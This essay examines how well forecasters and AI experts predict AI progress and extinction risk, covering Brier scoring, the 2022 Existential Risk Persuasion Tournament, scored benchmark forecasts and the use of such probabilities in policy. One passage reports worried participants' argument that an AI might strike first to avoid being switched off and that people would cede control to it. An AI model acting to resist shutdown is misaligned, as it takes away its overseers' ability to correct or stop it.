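The usual way to grade probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 70 per cent chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. If such events happen 70 per cent of the time, she averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

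The gap between 0.21 and 0.25 looks small, but it can reflect real skill. When a critic described the AI forecasts on the website Metaculus as near chance, its staff correctly replied that a score of 0.207 is not a coin flip. A forecaster who is 71 per cent confident in each prediction, and right that often, would get about that score, but would still be wrong about 29 per cent of the time.

Forecasts that run for decades are harder to grade. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reports that old forecasts are often too imprecise to mark right or wrong. Some of those that can be checked were fairly accurate. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. But populations change slowly, and demographers had a long series of past figures to extend.

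Tetlock also asked experts in 1988 and 1997 for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, and chose subjects that change slowly so that they had a reasonable chance of being right. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can improve long-range forecasts about a dangerous technology. This may not apply to superintelligence, because nobody has built one, whereas several countries had already built nuclear weapons by 1988.

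### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the most serious attempt so far to apply these methods to human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. Participants first made forecasts privately, then argued in teams and revised their forecasts. They could win money for explanations that their teammates found useful.

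Hadshar and the institute give the median forecasts about AI. In these forecasts, a catastrophe means more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
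| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Four months of argument did little to reconcile the experts and superforecasters on the chance of extinction by 2100. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, said in an interview that the experts' estimate fell from 6 to 3 per cent and the superforecasters' from 0.5 to 0.38 per cent (Rodriguez and Harris, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, 2024). The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger was reluctant to read much into even that change, because the news during those months could have reassured the experts without any influence from the superforecasters.

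The format may have been partly responsible. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, noticed nobody in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many of his fellow superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. In his account, which Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes at length, he also complains that the organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions. Another participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies to his comments, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. But people changed their minds just as little in the institute's follow-up project in 2023, where they spent dozens of hours on AI alone.

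Another explanation, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, is that participants looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they did not risk the embarrassment of soon being proved wrong. The most worried participants made extreme forecasts about the far future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. That fits the explanation, but it would also fit a sincere belief that AI will be harmless for some years and then very dangerous.

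Recruitment affected both groups. In comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers pointed out that experts were more likely than superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup (42 per cent against 9 per cent) and to have dropped out of the tournament (51 per cent against 19 per cent). Karger also knew of three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong, and he suspected that some of the most frightened experts had been too busy. The true gap between the two groups could therefore be wider or narrower than the tournament found.

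To reward forecasts for 2050 and 2100, the organisers paid participants for predicting what the others would say. People who were good at this tended to see less risk. Among the AI experts, the best fifth, only five people, gave a median of 0.24 per cent for extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' advantage at this task came from predicting one another. They are a small group who have spent years discussing forecasts together, so it is not obvious that this advantage reflects skill at predicting the future.

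### How the two groups did

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists four results about AI, all of which both groups had thought unlikely. The first three come from tests of language models on competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and questions about long passages of text.

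| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI reached the Olympiad standard in July 2025. On that question alone, the superforecasters' Brier score was about 0.95 and the experts' about 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

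The experts gave each of the four results two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The results are not independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and this decided all four questions. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent gives about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence that the experts understood AI better, but the real ratio is probably closer to 4 than to 65.

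Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, because the experts did better on AI but worse on other topics, most clearly climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, so they may have been more accurate on AI simply because they were optimistic and AI advanced quickly.

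Individual members of both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but they didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that assumed current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's, as Condorcet would have predicted, but it still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

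Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored 421 people's survey forecasts of where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had heard about the survey through a newsletter or social media. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to something like human extinction.

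| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn |
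| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey's respondents predicted benchmark results well but did badly on questions about the wider world. Although they were excited about AI, they expected only half the revenue that three AI companies were earning by the end of the year. They also expected the public to be about three times as concerned as it was. They gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but by the survey's criteria that danger did reach the higher level. The worried respondents mostly did not exaggerate what AI can do, although critics often suspect worried people of this.

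In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that anything they promised within six months would take six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

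Todd's own forecasts show how AI can progress faster than even people who think they are being bold predict. As a member of the LEAP panel, he predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. It scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had a large effect on economic output or employment. Todd chose which forecasts to review and graded his own, but the numbers are public and his choices cannot explain misses this large.

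Epoch's crowd forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was almost exactly right, while most of the forecasters Todd reviewed underestimated how fast AI would progress. Much of the difference is probably due to who was asked. People who sign up to forecast through an AI newsletter expect more progress than superforecasters do, and in these years the people who expected more were usually right.

The older surveys of researchers also underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked over 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd himself had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive,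 was one of the few people who predicted it, and Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

Some milestones, however, came later than expected. In Grace's 2016 survey, researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but in November 2026 Erdil was still predicting this for 2027. The same researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, and language models could do so by 2023. Researchers expected AI to master writing and mathematics later than it did and to fold laundry sooner than it could, so they were not simply too cautious.

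### From capabilities to catastrophe

All these results concern what AI can do. They don't show that the people who predicted them correctly will also be right about catastrophe.

There is a decent case that the superforecasters should now be more worried about AI than they were in 2022, because they underestimated its progress on all four questions. A person's estimate of the danger depends partly on how soon she thinks powerful AI will exist, so if she gets the timing wrong, she will get the danger wrong too. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or something equally transformative, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent.

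The same figures also show how little of the disagreement this explains. The AI experts who answered went from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. So before the assumption their estimate was about nine times the superforecasters', and after it still six times. Even if events had completely converted the superforecasters on the question of when AGI will arrive, most of the gap would remain. (The comparison is rough, because the later survey asked about extinction without naming AI as the cause, and only about 23 experts answered.)

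The remaining gap is about what a powerful AI would do and how people would respond. In the tournament, sceptics argued that killing millions of people in remote places would take an AI a great deal of effort for very little benefit, that governments would regulate dangerous systems, and that nobody would put an untrustworthy one in charge of anything vital. Worried participants replied that people would hand over control because AI would be much more efficient, that an AI might strike first to avoid being switched off, and that it might need to succeed only once. Even perfect predictions of the benchmarks in Epoch's table would not have shown which side was right.

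The institute checked whether participants who did better on the resolved questions saw more risk or less, and all the correlations were close to zero. This does not prove that short-range accuracy is unrelated to skill at judging long-range risk, because Karger had found that the most and least worried participants made surprisingly similar short-range forecasts. He said it is hard to tell a flat line from an exponential curve at the start. If both camps expect much the same from the next two years, the outcomes of those years can't show which camp understands the subject better.

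Questions on which the two camps disagree would be more informative, provided they resolve while people can still use the answer. The tournament included a few. The experts gave a 25 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2 or 3 per cent. The experts also gave a 9 per cent chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1 per cent. Even these questions are mostly about how powerful AI will become and how quickly. A forecaster's record on actual harm, such as the damage AI-assisted attacks do each year, would be more relevant, though small disasters may not predict large ones.

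Waiting to see whether AI causes extinction will not settle the disagreement. Astral Codex Ten observes that if humanity is still here in 2100, this will hardly show whether the experts' 3 per cent or the superforecasters' 0.4 per cent was the better estimate. The likelihood ratio in favour of the superforecasters would be 0.9962 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03, so a reader who began by trusting both groups equally would end the century 50.7 per cent confident in the superforecasters. If humanity died out because of AI, the evidence would favour the experts by a ratio of about 8, but no one would be left to use it.

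Tetlock and Karger knew about this problem before the tournament began. They had written in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) that existential risk offers only "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". AI forecasters have the same problem. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and says the next task is to learn how their accuracy decays on other kinds. An AI's excellent record on elections, like a superforecaster's, does not establish that its long-range forecasts are accurate.

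### Old warnings and old reassurances

Forecasts about the future can't be scored yet, so people often argue from past ones. Those who think the danger is exaggerated often cite the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines killed millions in that decade, but far fewer than he predicted, and food production grew faster than the population. Ehrlich was a distinguished scientist, but he specialised in butterflies, and his mistake was mostly about agriculture and economics. He correctly predicted that the population would keep growing fast but misjudged how people would respond, which is also what the two camps in the tournament disagreed about.

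People who think the danger is neglected can point to the space shuttle. After *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a fatal failure was. Managers said about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers said about 1 in 100. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging the seals on the booster rockets, and some had argued against the launch the night before. By the time the shuttle program ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. That outcome is about 260,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'.

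The shuttle flew 135 times, which was enough to settle a dispute about a small probability convincingly. For superintelligence there may be only one trial. Coxon's supporters might cite the shuttle engineers, who were right about its dangers when their bosses were wrong. But the engineers had damaged seals as evidence, and the dispute about superintelligence is largely about whether anybody has found comparable evidence.

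A third case is Hinton, one of the people now giving the warning. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Hospitals still employ and train radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists his prediction among four misses out of the five famous AI predictions it had settled by September. Like Hinton, the other three forecasters expected too much too soon: Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

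So the Ledger's readers conclude that AI forecasts are mostly hype, while Todd's readers conclude that almost everyone underestimated AI. Both reviews can be correct, because they graded different forecasts. The Ledger chooses "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be loud because they are extreme. Todd looked mostly at panel medians, which leave out the extremes.

Every list of historical parallels has the same problem. Suppose experts issued 1,000 serious warnings in the last century and 50 of them came true. A writer could fill a book with those 50 to alarm people, or with some of the other 950 to calm them, and neither book would show that the rate was 5 per cent. To estimate the real rate, somebody would have to decide what counts as an expert and a serious warning, and list the warnings before looking at how they turned out. They would also have to decide how to count warnings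 that didn't come true because people acted on them. Programmers spent years fixing computers before the year 2000, and very little went wrong on the day, so those warnings could be counted as either a false alarm or a success.

### Probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor discussed problems like these in a July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They described three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar cases, as an insurer does with drivers, but no species has built something more intelligent than itself before. The second is to calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with an asteroid's orbit, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and they called the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

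They added that a good record on other questions doesn't make such estimates reliable, because scoring rules barely penalize people for overestimating the probability of rare events. Under the Brier score, for example, someone who gives a 1 per cent chance to an event whose real chance is one in a million will nearly always score 0.0001, while a perfect forecaster would score almost exactly 0. A superforecaster could make that mistake for a whole career without losing that status.

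Karger's research supports them too. When he gave members of the public examples of rare events, their estimates of the chance of extinction through AI fell from 2 per cent to one in 30 million. When the researchers then removed the smallest of the examples, several people picked the smallest one left. He also describes how Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer that she was an optimist about AI and then put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15 per cent. He had not yet run the test on experts or superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities and may be harder to sway.

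The high stakes could justify acting on poor evidence, but only if the true risk isn't as low as the public's second answer. With 8 billion people alive, the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent amounts to about 30 million expected deaths and the experts' 3 per cent to 240 million, before counting future generations. Governments spend heavily to prevent much smaller losses. The public's second answer, however, amounts to about 270 expected deaths, fewer than many countries lose on their roads in a month. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that nobody can show whether the true figure is that low.

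Stopping AI could also do great harm. A long halt could delay cures, and a regime strong enough to enforce it worldwide could become a tyranny. The evidence for these dangers is no better than the evidence for danger from AI. But anyone who accepts a weakly supported chance of disaster as a reason to stop AI has to take a weakly supported chance of disaster from stopping it just as seriously.

It helps to ask how high the risk must be for a policy to be worthwhile. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of extinction. If its downsides are as bad as losing a million lives, it is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.025 per cent, and the experts and superforecasters in the tournament both put the risk well above that. If its downsides are as bad as losing 80 million lives, the risk has to be above 2 per cent, so the experts would support it and the superforecasters would not. Karger recommends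 using the forecasts in roughly this way. The disagreement doesn't matter much if both groups' forecasts lead to the same decision, but if they don't, whoever is making the decision should be much less sure of it.

The participants' choices fit this pattern. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, although they disagreed eightfold about how dangerous it was. They divided the time of 100 new researchers the same way. But when asked to allocate $50 billion from scratch, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first in their final answers. They apparently thought AI deserved more than the very little attention it was getting in 2022, but not that it was the greatest danger in the world.

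Narayanan and Kapoor reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. They wanted governments to address the risk with policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which they wrote with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, concedes more about the technology. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously that it may automate AI research, though they don't assume this leads to superintelligence. They still expect people and organisations to set the pace of its effects, and they see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. Nearly all the milestones that arrived earlier than forecast involved tasks with checkable answers. They recommend reforming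 institutions and making society better able to withstand shocks, which would be worthwhile at the superforecasters' estimate of the risk as well as the experts'. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would require much greater sacrifices, and whether it is justified depends on the size of the risk, which they think nobody can quantify.
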